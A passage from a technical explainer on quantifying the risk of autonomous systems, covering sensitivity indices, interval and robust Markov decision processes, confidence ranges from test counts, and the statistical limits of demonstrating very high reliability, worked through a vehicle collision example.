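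In the fog example, suppose f and g are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 0.1. The collision probability is then about 0.0011 with probability one quarter and 0.0001 otherwise. Each parameter has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. The difference between a parameter's total and first-order indices measures the influence of its interactions, as *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) explains. Here the interaction between f and g accounts for a third of the variance, although both derivatives at the best guess were zero.

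Sobol indices have drawbacks for safety work. The standard version assumes that the inputs are independent, whereas a foggy region may also have more hazards. Variance can also be a poor summary of a risk that might be anywhere from one in a million to one in a hundred, because the few highest values dominate it. Borgonovo (2007), in *A new uncertainty importance measure*, proposed an index that considers the whole distribution of the output and allows correlated inputs:

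**δ<sub>i</sub> = ½ E[∫ |f<sub>Y</sub>(y) − f<sub>Y|X<sub>i</sub></sub>(y)| dy]**

Here f<sub>Y</sub> is the probability density of the output, and the second density is the output's density once the analyst knows input i. The index is the average amount of probability that shifts when the analyst learns input i. It ranges from 0, for an irrelevant input, to 1. In the fog example, learning that f is 0 cuts the chance of the higher risk from 25% to 0, and learning that f is 0.1 raises it to 50%. A quarter of the probability shifts in either case, so δ is 0.25 for f and, by symmetry, for g.

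Analysts often switch to a logarithmic scale for small probabilities. According to *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025), this can substantially change Sobol indices but leaves Borgonovo's index, δ, unchanged. Researchers have since applied δ to estimates of AI cyber risk.

Both indices depend on the distributions the analyst chooses. Changing the probability of fog from 50% to 1% would change the indices, even with the same vehicle and controller. Estimating them can also take many runs of the model. Calculating derivatives at many points and combining them takes less computation. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that, for suitably smooth models, these derivative-based measures give upper bounds on the total Sobol indices.

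### Longer missions

The baseline trip lasts about 100 steps. If d is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the average trip is about 100 times as long, and

x = 0.000001/0.000101 ≈ 0.0099

or about 1 in 100. A wrong hazard rate then does far more damage. The table compares the baseline p of 0.001 with the busier road's 0.005.

| d | Steps of normal driving to arrive, on average | x if p = 0.001 | x if p = 0.005 | Relative sensitivity to p at p = 0.001 |
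|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.9999 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.0099 | 0.048 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.00000001 | 100 million | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.01 |

In the first two rows, the risk on the busier road is about five times the risk on the quieter one, so the relative error hardly changes. But the absolute error grows from 0.0004 to 0.038, which over a million trips means about 38,000 unexpected collisions instead of 400. On extremely long missions, a collision is almost certain at either hazard rate, so p hardly matters.

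Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show how far such errors can accumulate in any finite model. Take two models with the same states, and suppose that in every state the absolute differences between their transition probabilities add up to at most ε. After t steps, their probability distributions over the states still overlap by at least (1 − ε/2)<sup>t</sup>. The probability of a collision within t steps can therefore differ by at most

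**1 − (1 − ε/2)<sup>t</sup>**

The bound depends only on the error per step and the number of steps. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.005 also lowers the probability of continuing normally by 0.004, so ε is 0.008. Over 100 steps the bound is 0.33, whereas the true difference over a whole trip is about 0.0004. Over 10,000 steps the bound is practically 1, which gives no useful information. The bound is loose because it allows for all the misplaced probability leading straight to a collision, whereas the controller handles 999 hazards in 1,000.

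A bound based on relative errors avoids the dependence on mission length. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, relies on an older theorem that writes such probabilities as a ratio of two sums of products, with no subtraction. Each product has one transition probability for every state that a run can still leave. The vehicle has two such states, normal driving and facing a hazard, and the ratio is

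pq/(pq + dq + d(1 − q))

which simplifies to the familiar formula. If every transition probability is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value, a product of n of them is within a factor of (1 + ε)<sup>n</sup>. The ratio is then within a factor of (1 + ε)<sup>2n</sup>. For the vehicle, errors of up to 1% in every transition can change the collision probability by at most about 4%, however long the trip, and the worst actual change is about 3%.

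This bound is weak for chains with many states. With 1,000 states and the same 1% errors, it allows the probability to be wrong by a factor of more than 400 million. *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (2013) instead calculates condition numbers for the particular chain. These measure how quickly the chain's reachability probability can change as small errors grow. Chatterjee's bound also requires the true chain and the model to have the same possible transitions, because the risk can jump when a transition's probability may be exactly zero.

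## Worst-case and best-case bounds when probabilities are known only as ranges

The error bounds of Chatterjee and of Lobel and Parr have to hold for every model of a certain kind, so they can be far too wide for any particular one. An analyst who has a range for each transition probability in a specific model can get tighter bounds by using software to find the lowest and highest collision probabilities that those ranges allow.

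### Interval MDPs and robust MDPs

An interval MDP is an MDP that specifies a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability. It represents every ordinary MDP whose probabilities fall within these bounds and add to 1 for each state and action. If the controller is fixed, no choice of action remains and the model is an interval Markov chain.

A robust MDP is more general because it allows any set of transition probabilities. Its value is calculated using the worst member of the set. Suilen and colleagues describe two common alternatives to ranges. The set can contain every distribution within some distance of an estimate, or it can be a short list of candidate environments, such as dry, wet and icy roads for a vehicle.

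Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) introduced interval MDPs as bounded-parameter MDPs. Their journal article, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), proposes them for cases where prior probabilities for the parameter values are unavailable, and assigns each state a range of values instead of a single one. Iyengar (2005), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, extended the theory to other kinds of sets.

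### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary Markov chain, the collision probability of a state is the weighted average of its successors' collision probabilities. In a robust MDP the weights are uncertain, so nature, the imagined opponent, picks the allowed weights that make the average as high as possible. The agent then picks the action for which this worst average is lowest. If V(s) is the worst-case collision probability from state s, then V is 1 in a collision state, and in every other state

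**V(s) = min<sub>a</sub> max<sub>μ ∈ P(s,a)</sub> Σ<sub>s′</sub> μ(s′)V(s′)**

Here P(s,a) is the set of allowed distributions over next states when the agent takes action a in state s, and μ is one of those distributions. This is the robust Bellman equation for reachability. With a frozen controller, the minimum over actions disappears. Replacing "max" with "min" gives the best case, in which the transition probabilities are those most favorable to the agent.

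The maximum over μ is called the inner problem. For interval MDPs, solving it takes only a sorted list and some subtraction. Suppose a vehicle's next state can be a collision, a near miss or a safe state. The near miss has the value 0.2, meaning a vehicle there has a 20% chance of a later collision.

| Next state | Value | Allowed probability | Nature's worst choice | Nature's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
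| Collision | 1 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Near miss | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Safe | 0 | 0.75 to 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The procedure first gives every next state its lower bound. These add up to 0.81, which leaves 0.19 to distribute. For the worst case, the most dangerous state comes first. The collision can take another 0.04 before it reaches its upper bound, and the near miss can take the remaining 0.15. The result is

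0.05 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.09

For the best case, the safe state comes first and receives all 0.19. The collision and the near miss stay at their lower bounds, so the collision probability is 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.02. The collision probability from this state is therefore between 0.02 and 0.09.

The order matters because moving probability from a less dangerous state to a more dangerous one always raises the average. Often the spare probability runs out partway down the list. If the safe state had a lower bound of 0.80, only 0.14 would be left to distribute. The collision would still receive 0.04, but the near miss would receive only the remaining 0.10, for a total of 0.15, and the upper bound on the average would fall to 0.08.

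### Robust value iteration

The values of the next states are usually unknown at the start because they depend on one another. Robust value iteration starts by setting V to 1 in collision states and 0 everywhere else. It then solves the inner problem in every state, replaces the old values with the new ones, and repeats until the values stop changing.

Suppose the hazard probability p in the four-state vehicle example lies between 0.001 and 0.005, the failure probability q between 0.0005 and 0.002, and the arrival probability d between 0.008 and 0.012. The probability of continuing to drive normally then lies between 0.983 and 0.991. In the first round, the value of facing a hazard rises to 0.002, the highest allowed q. In the second round, the value of normal driving rises to 0.005 × 0.002, or 0.00001. In the third, the value of normal driving reaches about 0.00002, because the vehicle may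 also continue driving and meet a hazard later. It is about 0.0007 after 100 rounds and settles at about 0.00125, or 1 in 800.

The formula from the first section confirms this. In the worst case, p and q are at their highest and d is at its lowest, so x is 0.00001/0.00801, or about 1 in 800. In the best case, p and q are at their lowest and d is at its highest, so x is 0.0000005/0.0120005, or about 1 in 24,000. The two bounds differ by a factor of 30, although no single input is uncertain by more than a factor of 5.

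The values approach the worst case from below, so a program that stops too early understates the risk. After 100 rounds it would report little more than half the true figure. A second calculation that starts every undecided state at 1 approaches the answer from above, and the program can stop when the two values are nearly equal. This works for the vehicle because every trip ends. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives a small model in which the upper value stays at 1 forever while the lower value settles at 0.1. To close such gaps, the paper's method shrinks the upper values slightly in each round, which makes the result slightly imprecise.

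How much extra computation robustness requires depends on the inner problem. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) concluded in an early version of their work, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, that it adds practically no computation. But in Iyengar's tests on random models, robust value iteration took about twice as long as ordinary value iteration with 500 states and almost five times as long with 2,000. Both methods needed about 154 rounds, so the extra time went into the inner problem. Iyengar's uncertainty sets were more complicated than ranges, and the code was preliminary.

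### Rectangular sets

The robust Bellman equation finds the worst-case transition probabilities separately for each state and action. This gives the true worst case only if the set of models is rectangular, meaning that the probabilities chosen for one state and action do not restrict those chosen for another. An interval MDP is always rectangular because each range restricts only one transition, but the real uncertainty may not be.

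Iyengar illustrates the problem with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are each blue or green. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. Let b be the probability of blue, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The ball is not green with probability 1/3 + b, and a ball that is not green is red with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + b). Multiplying the two gives 1/3, the known chance of red, whatever b is. But a rectangular model allows b to have one value for the announcement and another for the colour, so the calculated chance of red ranges from 1/9 to 1.

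Sometimes nature's choices are linked only between actions in the same state. In the earlier example, braking fails with probability r and swerving with probability 0.002 − r, where r lies between 0.0005 and 0.0015. An interval MDP gives each action its own range, so the lowest failure probability the vehicle can guarantee is 0.0015. Now suppose that nature has to set a single r without seeing the vehicle's action. The vehicle can toss a fair coin to choose between braking and swerving, and it then fails with probability

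½r + ½(0.002 − r) = 0.001

whatever r is. Keeping the link between the actions cuts the guaranteed failure probability by a third, but only for a vehicle that acts at random.

In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem worked out how such links affect the difficulty of the problem. The following results, as Suilen and colleagues summarise them, apply to discounted rewards when any mixture of two allowed models is also allowed.

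| Where nature's choices are linked | Kind of policy the agent may need | Difficulty of finding a policy's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (rectangular) | One fixed action in each state | Polynomial time |
| Between actions in the same state | Fixed odds for each action in a state | Polynomial time |
| Between different states | Odds that depend on the whole history | NP-hard |

Berthon and colleagues found a similar pattern for reachability. Checking whether a limit holds under every policy takes polynomial time if each transition can vary independently, but no polynomial-time method is known when transitions share parameters.

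These results assume that the agent can see the current state, but a real controller has only its sensor readings. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves that robust models with hidden states are equivalent to games in which the players have incomplete information, so no algorithm can always decide whether some policy keeps the worst-case collision probability below a given limit. An analyst assessing a frozen controller avoids this difficulty because they don't have to search for a policy.

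### Whether nature chooses once or at every visit

A range for the hazard rate can describe a fixed number that nobody has measured precisely, which researchers call static uncertainty. The worst or best case is then calculated using a single value that stays the same every time the run returns to a given state. The range can also describe a rate that really changes, for example with the weather. Researchers call this dynamic uncertainty, and the calculation can then use a different value at each visit.

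Robust value iteration allows the transition probabilities to change within their ranges at each visit to a state. Iyengar proved that this does not change the worst case if the set of allowed probabilities is rectangular and the policy is stationary, meaning it treats a state the same way at every visit. The worst distribution in a state depends only on the values of the next states, which are the same each time, so varying the distribution cannot make the worst case worse. For the four-state vehicle, the upper bound of 1 in 800 holds whether the hazard rate is fixed at 0.005 or varies between 0.001 and 0.005.

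Whether conditions stay fixed or can change at every step matters for a controller that learns while it operates. If the road surface is the same for the whole trip, a vehicle that has skidded at its first few stops can start braking earlier. This doesn't work if the surface can change arbitrarily between stops, because past skids are then no guide to the next one. A worst-case calculation that allows such changes therefore leaves out the benefit of learning and can make an adaptive controller look more dangerous than it is.

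Safety targets often concern the chance of a collision within a set time, and the worst conditions with an hour left may not be the worst with a second left. The worst-case bound reflects this difference only if the probabilities can change within their ranges over time, rather than staying fixed.

Iyengar suggests that the right assumption often depends on the time scale. In a road network, traffic delays may well have changed by the time a traveller returns to the same junction, so choosing new probabilities at each visit is reasonable. Data move through a computer network so fast that conditions may be the same at the next visit.

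### The cost of ignoring a shared parameter

Suppose a robot leaves a building through a gate and later has to come back through it. The gate is open with probability v each time, independently of the last. The robot is trapped outside if it finds the gate open on the way out and closed on the way back, which happens with probability v(1 − v).

If v lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the probability v(1 − v) that the gate is open on the way out and closed on the way back lies between 0.21 and 0.25. It is highest at v = 0.5 and lowest at either end of the range. An interval model, however, gives the open gate on the way out and the closed gate on the way back separate ranges, both from 0.3 to 0.7, that vary independently. The lower bound becomes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the upper bound 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. This upper bound is almost twice the true maximum, and it requires the gate to be usually open on the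 way out and usually closed on the way back.

Parameter lifting has the same weakness, because it also gives each state its own copy of a parameter. Splitting the region works here too. Checking v from 0.3 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.7 separately narrows the bounds to 0.15 and 0.35.

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses shared parameters differently, to narrow the ranges themselves. One of its examples is a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a command arrives is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of the channels and v₁ and v₂ are known weights that depend on the rover's position. The usual method estimates a separate range for every position. But the same two reliabilities apply at every position, so a good estimate at one position also gives information about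 all the others.

Their method starts from the separate ranges, each of which rules out some values of the parameters. A range from l to u at one position, for instance, means that

l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u

The set of values that satisfies all these conditions is often much smaller than any one range would suggest. If no values satisfy them all, the assumed formulas are probably wrong.

Finding the exact worst case over the joint region is NP-hard in general, because the same parameters affect many states. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore offer three approximations, all of which are rectangular and contain the joint region:

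- **Separate choices from the region.** Nature picks any point in the joint region for each state and action, and may pick a different one each time. This gives the narrowest bounds but requires the program to solve many optimisation problems in every round.
- **One range per formula.** The program finds the lowest and highest value of each transition formula over the joint region. The result is an ordinary interval MDP with narrower ranges.
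- **One range per parameter.** The program finds the lowest and highest value of each parameter and calculates the transition ranges from those. This takes less preparation than one range per formula when there are many more formulas than parameters, but the ranges can be wider than the original ones.

The researchers compared these with the usual method on the same 100,000 simulated runs of each model. The usual method already pooled data from transitions with identical formulas. The table gives 99.9% confidence bounds on the value of one policy. The value is a probability for the aircraft and the rover, and an expected reward for the others.

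| Model | States | Usual ranges | One range per parameter | One range per formula | Separate choices from the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.550 to 0.928 | 0.754 to 0.850 | 0.769 to 0.838 |
| Mars rover | 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.044 to 0.922 | 0.599 to 0.635 | Over 2 hours |
| Betting game | 93,825 | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 | 56.5 to 65.5 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
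| Engagement | 1,994 | 38.4 to 49.3 | 16.6 to 5,422 | 39.8 to 45.0 | 39.8 to 45.0 |
| Parallel betting | 151,556 | 13 to 110 | 25.4 to 31.7 | Over 2 hours | Over 2 hours |

The practical gain is largest for the rover. The usual ranges were consistent with the policy always failing, while using one range per formula on the same data gave a chance of success of around 60% and took 38 minutes instead of 36. Parallel betting timed out because each of its about 185,000 different formulas needs its own range.

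These gains depend on knowing the formulas. The approximations also leave part of the original problem unsolved, since the parameters can still take different values in different states. If the joint region for the gate were v from 0.3 to 0.7, all three would again give 0.09 to 0.49.

### Ranges that include zero

In the definition of an interval MDP that Suilen and colleagues use, each range either has a lower bound above zero or contains only zero, so every model in the set has the same possible transitions. Real data do not always fit this rule. The driving recordings of Popov and colleagues contained no examples of some transitions, whose probabilities could therefore be zero or small but positive.

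In the vehicle example, a collision on a trip that never ends is certain for any positive pq but impossible if pq is exactly 0. If p is positive and q lies between 0 and 0.001, the bounds on the collision probability are 0 and 1. Raising the lower bound on q to one in a trillion changes both bounds to 1.

Some analysts replace a lower bound of zero with a tiny positive number so that standard methods apply. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that this assumes the analyst already knows which transitions are possible. If that assumption is wrong, the replacement can create a false guarantee. For example, a vehicle on a road without hazards might have d between 0 and 0.01. If d is 0, the vehicle never arrives, but raising the lower bound to one in a trillion makes its eventual arrival certain in the model.

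The replacement is unnecessary for a plain reachability probability because, according to Schnitzer and colleagues, robust value iteration can directly handle ranges that include zero. It is harder to handle more complicated requirements, such as that a drone must return to its charging station again and again. Bahmani and colleagues, who studied such requirements, call an interval MDP stable if it follows Suilen and colleagues' rule, and unstable if some range includes both zero and positive values.

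They proved that, for stable models, an analyst can use the familiar shortcut of finding the states from which the agent can meet the requirement with probability 1, then calculating the worst-case probability of reaching them. The first step is the same as for an ordinary MDP because nature cannot remove any transition.

In an unstable model, nature can remove transitions, and the shortcut may fail. Bahmani and colleagues give an example in which the best policy meets the requirement with probability at least 2/3. Nature can send the run back to an earlier state each time, so that it never reaches a state where success is certain, but a run that goes back forever still meets the requirement. The shortcut does not account for this, so it selects a different action and gives a probability of only 1/3. A correct analysis has to treat the model as a full game between the agent and nature, which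 generally takes more computation. The researchers tested only stable models, the largest with 14.9 million transitions.

### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

Nature is a device for calculating bounds, and the real environment is usually not adversarial. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on the drone's policy, so planning only for the worst wind may be too conservative. A worst case also assumes that every uncertain input takes its most harmful value at once. For the vehicle, this assumption gives a collision probability more than 12 times the baseline of 1 in 10,000.

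A worst-case bound can also fail to distinguish a good policy from a bad one. Abate and colleagues describe an agent that earns rewards only in a second state. One action takes it there with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0 and neither action reaches the second state, so a purely robust method treats them as equally good, even though the second action is better for every other value of ξ.

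The researchers propose choosing a policy that is best-effort from among those with the best worst case. A policy is best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under every allowed model and better under at least one. They proved that a policy with both properties always exists when the transition probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in other states, and that finding one takes only slightly more computation than robust value iteration.

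This method only breaks ties between policies with the same worst-case probability. Suppose policy A has a worst-case collision probability of 1 in 1,000, while policy B has one of 1 in 990 but is ten times safer than A on every road the vehicle is likely to use. The method still chooses A. It leaves the worst-case figure unchanged, so it helps a designer choosing a policy more than an assessor who needs a less pessimistic bound.

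A narrower set can lower the upper bound. If more testing showed that the vehicle's p was at most 0.0015 and its q at most 0.001, the upper bound would fall from 1 in 800 to about 1 in 5,300, which meets the limit of one collision in 5,000 trips. Shared parameters can have a similar effect without new data, as in the rover example. But a set that is too narrow may exclude the true model, and the upper bound is then not guaranteed to hold. How much an analyst can safely narrow a range depends on the data behind it.

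Reporting both bounds shows how pessimistic the worst case may be. The system meets its target under every allowed model if the upper bound is below the limit, and fails under all of them if the lower bound is above it. The vehicle's original bounds of 1 in 24,000 and 1 in 800 lie on either side of the 1 in 5,000 limit, so the ranges are too wide to show whether it meets the target.

Both bounds have to describe the same policy. The standard best-case calculation finds the policy that does best when the probabilities take their most favorable values, which may not be the policy the operator intends to use. Schnitzer and colleagues avoid this by calculating both bounds for one fixed policy. Even then, the bounds don't show which values between them are more likely, so an operator who sees 1 in 800 cannot tell whether it is realistic or extremely remote.

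## From test data to ranges

Ranges for transition probabilities usually come from counting events. Suppose the vehicle's operator records 20 hazards in 20,000 steps of normal driving, then stages 5,000 hazards on a test track and sees the controller fail 5 times. Both counts give an estimate of 0.001, the baseline value of p and of q. But the estimate of q is much less certain, because it is based on 5 events rather than 20.

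### Turning a count into a range

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, is a standard range for a single probability. If an event occurs k times in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95% interval is the probability u at which k or fewer events would occur only 2.5% of the time:

**Σ<sub>i=0…k</sub> C(n,i) u<sup>i</sup>(1 − u)<sup>n−i</sup> = 0.025**

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. The lower end is the probability at which k or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time. Software solves both equations numerically.

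| Parameter | Data | Estimate | 95% range | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 20 hazards in 20,000 steps | 0.001 | 0.0006 to 0.0015 | 2.5 |
| q | 5 failures in 5,000 hazard tests | 0.001 | 0.0003 to 0.0023 | 7 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler but usually wider range. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share of events is within a margin η of the true probability, where

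**η = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))**

For a 95% range, δ is 0.05. The margin is then 0.0096 for p and 0.019 for q, so p could be as high as 0.011 and q as high as 0.020. With these values, the formula for x gives a collision probability of about 1 in 48, which is too high to be useful for a vehicle that probably crashes once in 10,000 trips.

Hoeffding's η depends only on the number of trials, so it doesn't account for the fact that counts of a rare event vary much less than counts of an event that happens half the time. With Hoeffding's inequality, the operator would need about 7.4 million steps of driving to get p within 0.0005 of its estimate, whereas the Clopper-Pearson interval comes close to that with 20,000. Hoeffding's inequality is still popular in theoretical work because the formula is easy to handle.

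A third method covers all the possible next states of a state at once. Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003 that if a state has m possible successors, then with probability at least 1 − δ the absolute errors in their estimated probabilities add up to at most

**√(2 ln((2<sup>m</sup> − 2)/δ)/n)**

Schnitzer and colleagues mention the Weissman bound as a common alternative to separate ranges. With three successors, as in normal driving, it allows exactly the same models as three Hoeffding ranges that share the same δ. With more successors, the two methods differ. For example, with 20,000 observations of a state with ten successors and a δ of 0.05, the Weissman bound lets any one probability be wrong by up to 0.016, compared with 0.012 for the Hoeffding ranges. But it also limits the total misplaced probability to 0.016, while the separate ranges allow five probabilities to rise and the other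 five to fall, misplacing up to 0.061 in all. The model built with the Weissman bound is therefore a robust MDP but not an interval MDP.

### Sharing the permitted error

A range with 95% confidence can miss the true value up to 5% of the time. A model with many such ranges will probably contain at least one miss, and the worst-case bound is then no longer guaranteed. The usual remedy is the union bound, by which the probability of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the separate miss probabilities, whether or not the ranges are independent.

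For the vehicle, two ranges at 95% confidence each give a joint confidence of at least 90%, by the union bound. If the road data and the track tests are independent, multiplying 0.95 by 0.95 gives 90.25%, which is only 0.25 percentage points higher.

An analyst who wants a particular joint confidence can divide the total permitted error equally among all the transitions, as Schnitzer and colleagues do. Even in a large model, this widens the ranges only modestly because δ appears inside a logarithm in Hoeffding's formula. Splitting an error of 0.1% among a million ranges makes each range only about 1.7 times as wide as it would be with the whole 0.1%. Missing data are a bigger problem. If the recordings contain no examples of an action in some state, the range for each of its transition probabilities can only be 0 to 1.

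When two transitions have the same formula in a parametric model, their counts are evidence about the same number, so the analyst can pool them. Suppose a route has four roads, and on each the operator saw 5 hazards in 5,000 steps. Separate 95% ranges would each run from about 0.0003 to 0.0023. If the hazard rate is the same on all four roads, the pooled count is 20 in 20,000, and the range narrows to about 0.0006 to 0.0015. The analyst also no longer has to divide the permitted error among four ranges. But if the rates differ, the pooled range describes their average and may exclude the rate on the most dangerous road.

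### The vehicle's range

The collision probability x rises with both p and q, so it is lowest when both are at the lower ends of their ranges and highest when both are at the upper ends. Suppose the operator knows from the length of the route that d is 0.01. Then x lies between about 0.00002 (1 in 50,000) and 0.00036 (1 in 2,800). The operator can report this range with at least 90% joint confidence. The true coverage is probably somewhat higher, because p can fall outside its range while x stays inside.

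For 95% joint confidence, each parameter needs a 97.5% range, which widens the bounds on x to about 0.000015 and 0.00042. Neither result shows whether the vehicle meets its limit of one collision in 5,000 trips (0.0002).

Most of the width of the range for x comes from uncertainty about q. If the operator learned that p was exactly 0.001, the upper bound on x would fall only to 0.00023, still above the limit. Learning that q was exactly 0.001 would lower it to 0.00015, below the limit. So the next month of work should go into hazard tests rather than more driving. If the controller kept failing once in 1,000 tests, about 57,000 tests would be enough to lower the upper bound to 0.0002 with the existing data on p, more than 11 times as many as the operator has run so far.

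### What a confidence level promises

A 95% confidence level means that if many teams collected data in the same way and calculated a range from it, at least 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) defines confidence this way, as a probability over the datasets that a team might have collected. The 95% is not the probability that the true q lies between 0.0003 and 0.0023 given this particular dataset. Calculating that probability requires a prior distribution for q.

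The difference matters most for teams with unlucky data. If q really is 0.001, about one team in 150 would see no failures in 5,000 tests. Its 95% range for q would run from 0 to about 0.0007, which excludes the true value. The team couldn't detect the problem from its own results, and the vehicle would look safer than it is.

The coverage guarantee also depends on how the team collected the data. The trials must be independent, and the team must fix their number in advance. A team that keeps testing until its range looks good enough does not get 95% coverage from these formulas. If engineers update the controller after a failure, the earlier tests describe a different controller. A confidence level accounts only for random variation in sampling within the environment where the data came from. For a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect fresh data there and calculate a separate probability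 that the old ranges still apply.

### Tests without failures

Developers often run a test and see no failures. The Clopper-Pearson equation then becomes very simple, because the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A safety claim needs only an upper bound, so the analyst can use the whole 5% error on that side:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, after 5,000 clean hazard tests, the 95% upper bound on q would be 0.0006.

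To claim a failure probability below one in a million, a developer therefore needs about 3 million clean trials. Failures during the test raise the requirement:

| Failures seen | Trials needed for a 95% upper bound of one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |

A system is also likely to pass such a test only if it is much more reliable than the claim requires. A system that fails on average once in 2 million trials meets the target, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, it would have to fail no more than about once in 28 million trials.

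A model can reduce the amount of driving needed for a test, but not the number of hazards. Suppose the target is one collision in a million trips. A direct test would take 3 million trips, or about 300 million steps, during which the vehicle would meet roughly 300,000 hazards. With the present upper bound on p, the formula requires q to be below about 0.0000065, which takes around 460,000 clean hazard tests to show. These tests skip the uneventful driving between hazards, but the operator has to trust that the staged hazards resemble the real ones.

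Such shortcuts are not enough for some targets. Directly confirming that an automated driving system meets the European Union's indicative criterion of one fatality per ten million hours would take 30 million hours of driving without a fatality. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving day and night would need almost three and a half years to accumulate those hours.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft and similar systems, where the requirement can be a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that exactly meets this requirement fails once in ten billion hours on average. Seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

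They also examined reliability growth models, a popular way around the problem. These models predict the reliability of the final program from the trend in failure rates as engineers find and fix bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required level, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. For the other five programs in the experiment, it would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

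Butler and Finelli also rejected the workaround of having several teams write the program separately and multiplying the versions' small failure probabilities together. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates.

The obstacle is the number of trials rather than the number of years. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month could be tested in only 16 days if each input took a tenth of a second to check. They thought this of little use for flight control, where inputs arrive ten times a second. Developers can now run many more trials in simulation than they could in 1993, but the results depend on how well the simulator reproduces the environment.

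Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit in the same year by a Bayesian route. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all values as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

**t/(t + s)**

A test of 1,000 hours without a failure gives an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours, but only about one chance in 1,000 of another million. An assessor who wants good odds of a million failure-free hours after such a short test must have been almost as confident before it. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

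### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually know something about a system before the test, such as the quality of its development process or the record of similar systems. Standard Bayesian inference can use this knowledge but requires a complete prior distribution. When a test shows no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, which is the part nobody can justify.

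Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial prior. The assessor might say, "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in ten million hours", and leave the rest of the prior unspecified. Infinitely many distributions agree with this statement. The method uses the one that gives the highest expected failure rate after the test.

Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, extended the method to events that can happen at any moment, and derived lower as well as upper bounds. If θ is the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most ε, their result implies that after t clean hours, with t below 1/ε, the expected rate is at most

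**ε + ((1 − θ)/θ) × e<sup>εt − 1</sup>/t**

The first term is the failure rate the assessor already believed in. The second comes from the remaining doubt, and it shrinks as failure-free hours accumulate, because a system with a high failure rate would probably have failed by then. With θ at 0.9 and ε at one in ten million, the bound falls below one in a million after about 46,000 failure-free hours, compared with the 3 million that the rule of three would require.

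The two figures mean different things, since one concerns an expected rate and the other a confidence bound. Most of the saving also comes from the assumption. An assessor who is 50% sure of the same ε needs about 430,000 hours. If ε is instead one in a million, an assessor who is 90% sure of it can never get the bound down to one in a million, because the bound always stays above ε. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore answers Littlewood and Strigini only where good evidence already supports a rate better than the one claimed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even a partial prior can be hard to establish, and expert judgement about rare disasters is itself a difficult subject.

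### An underwater robot that updates its own ranges

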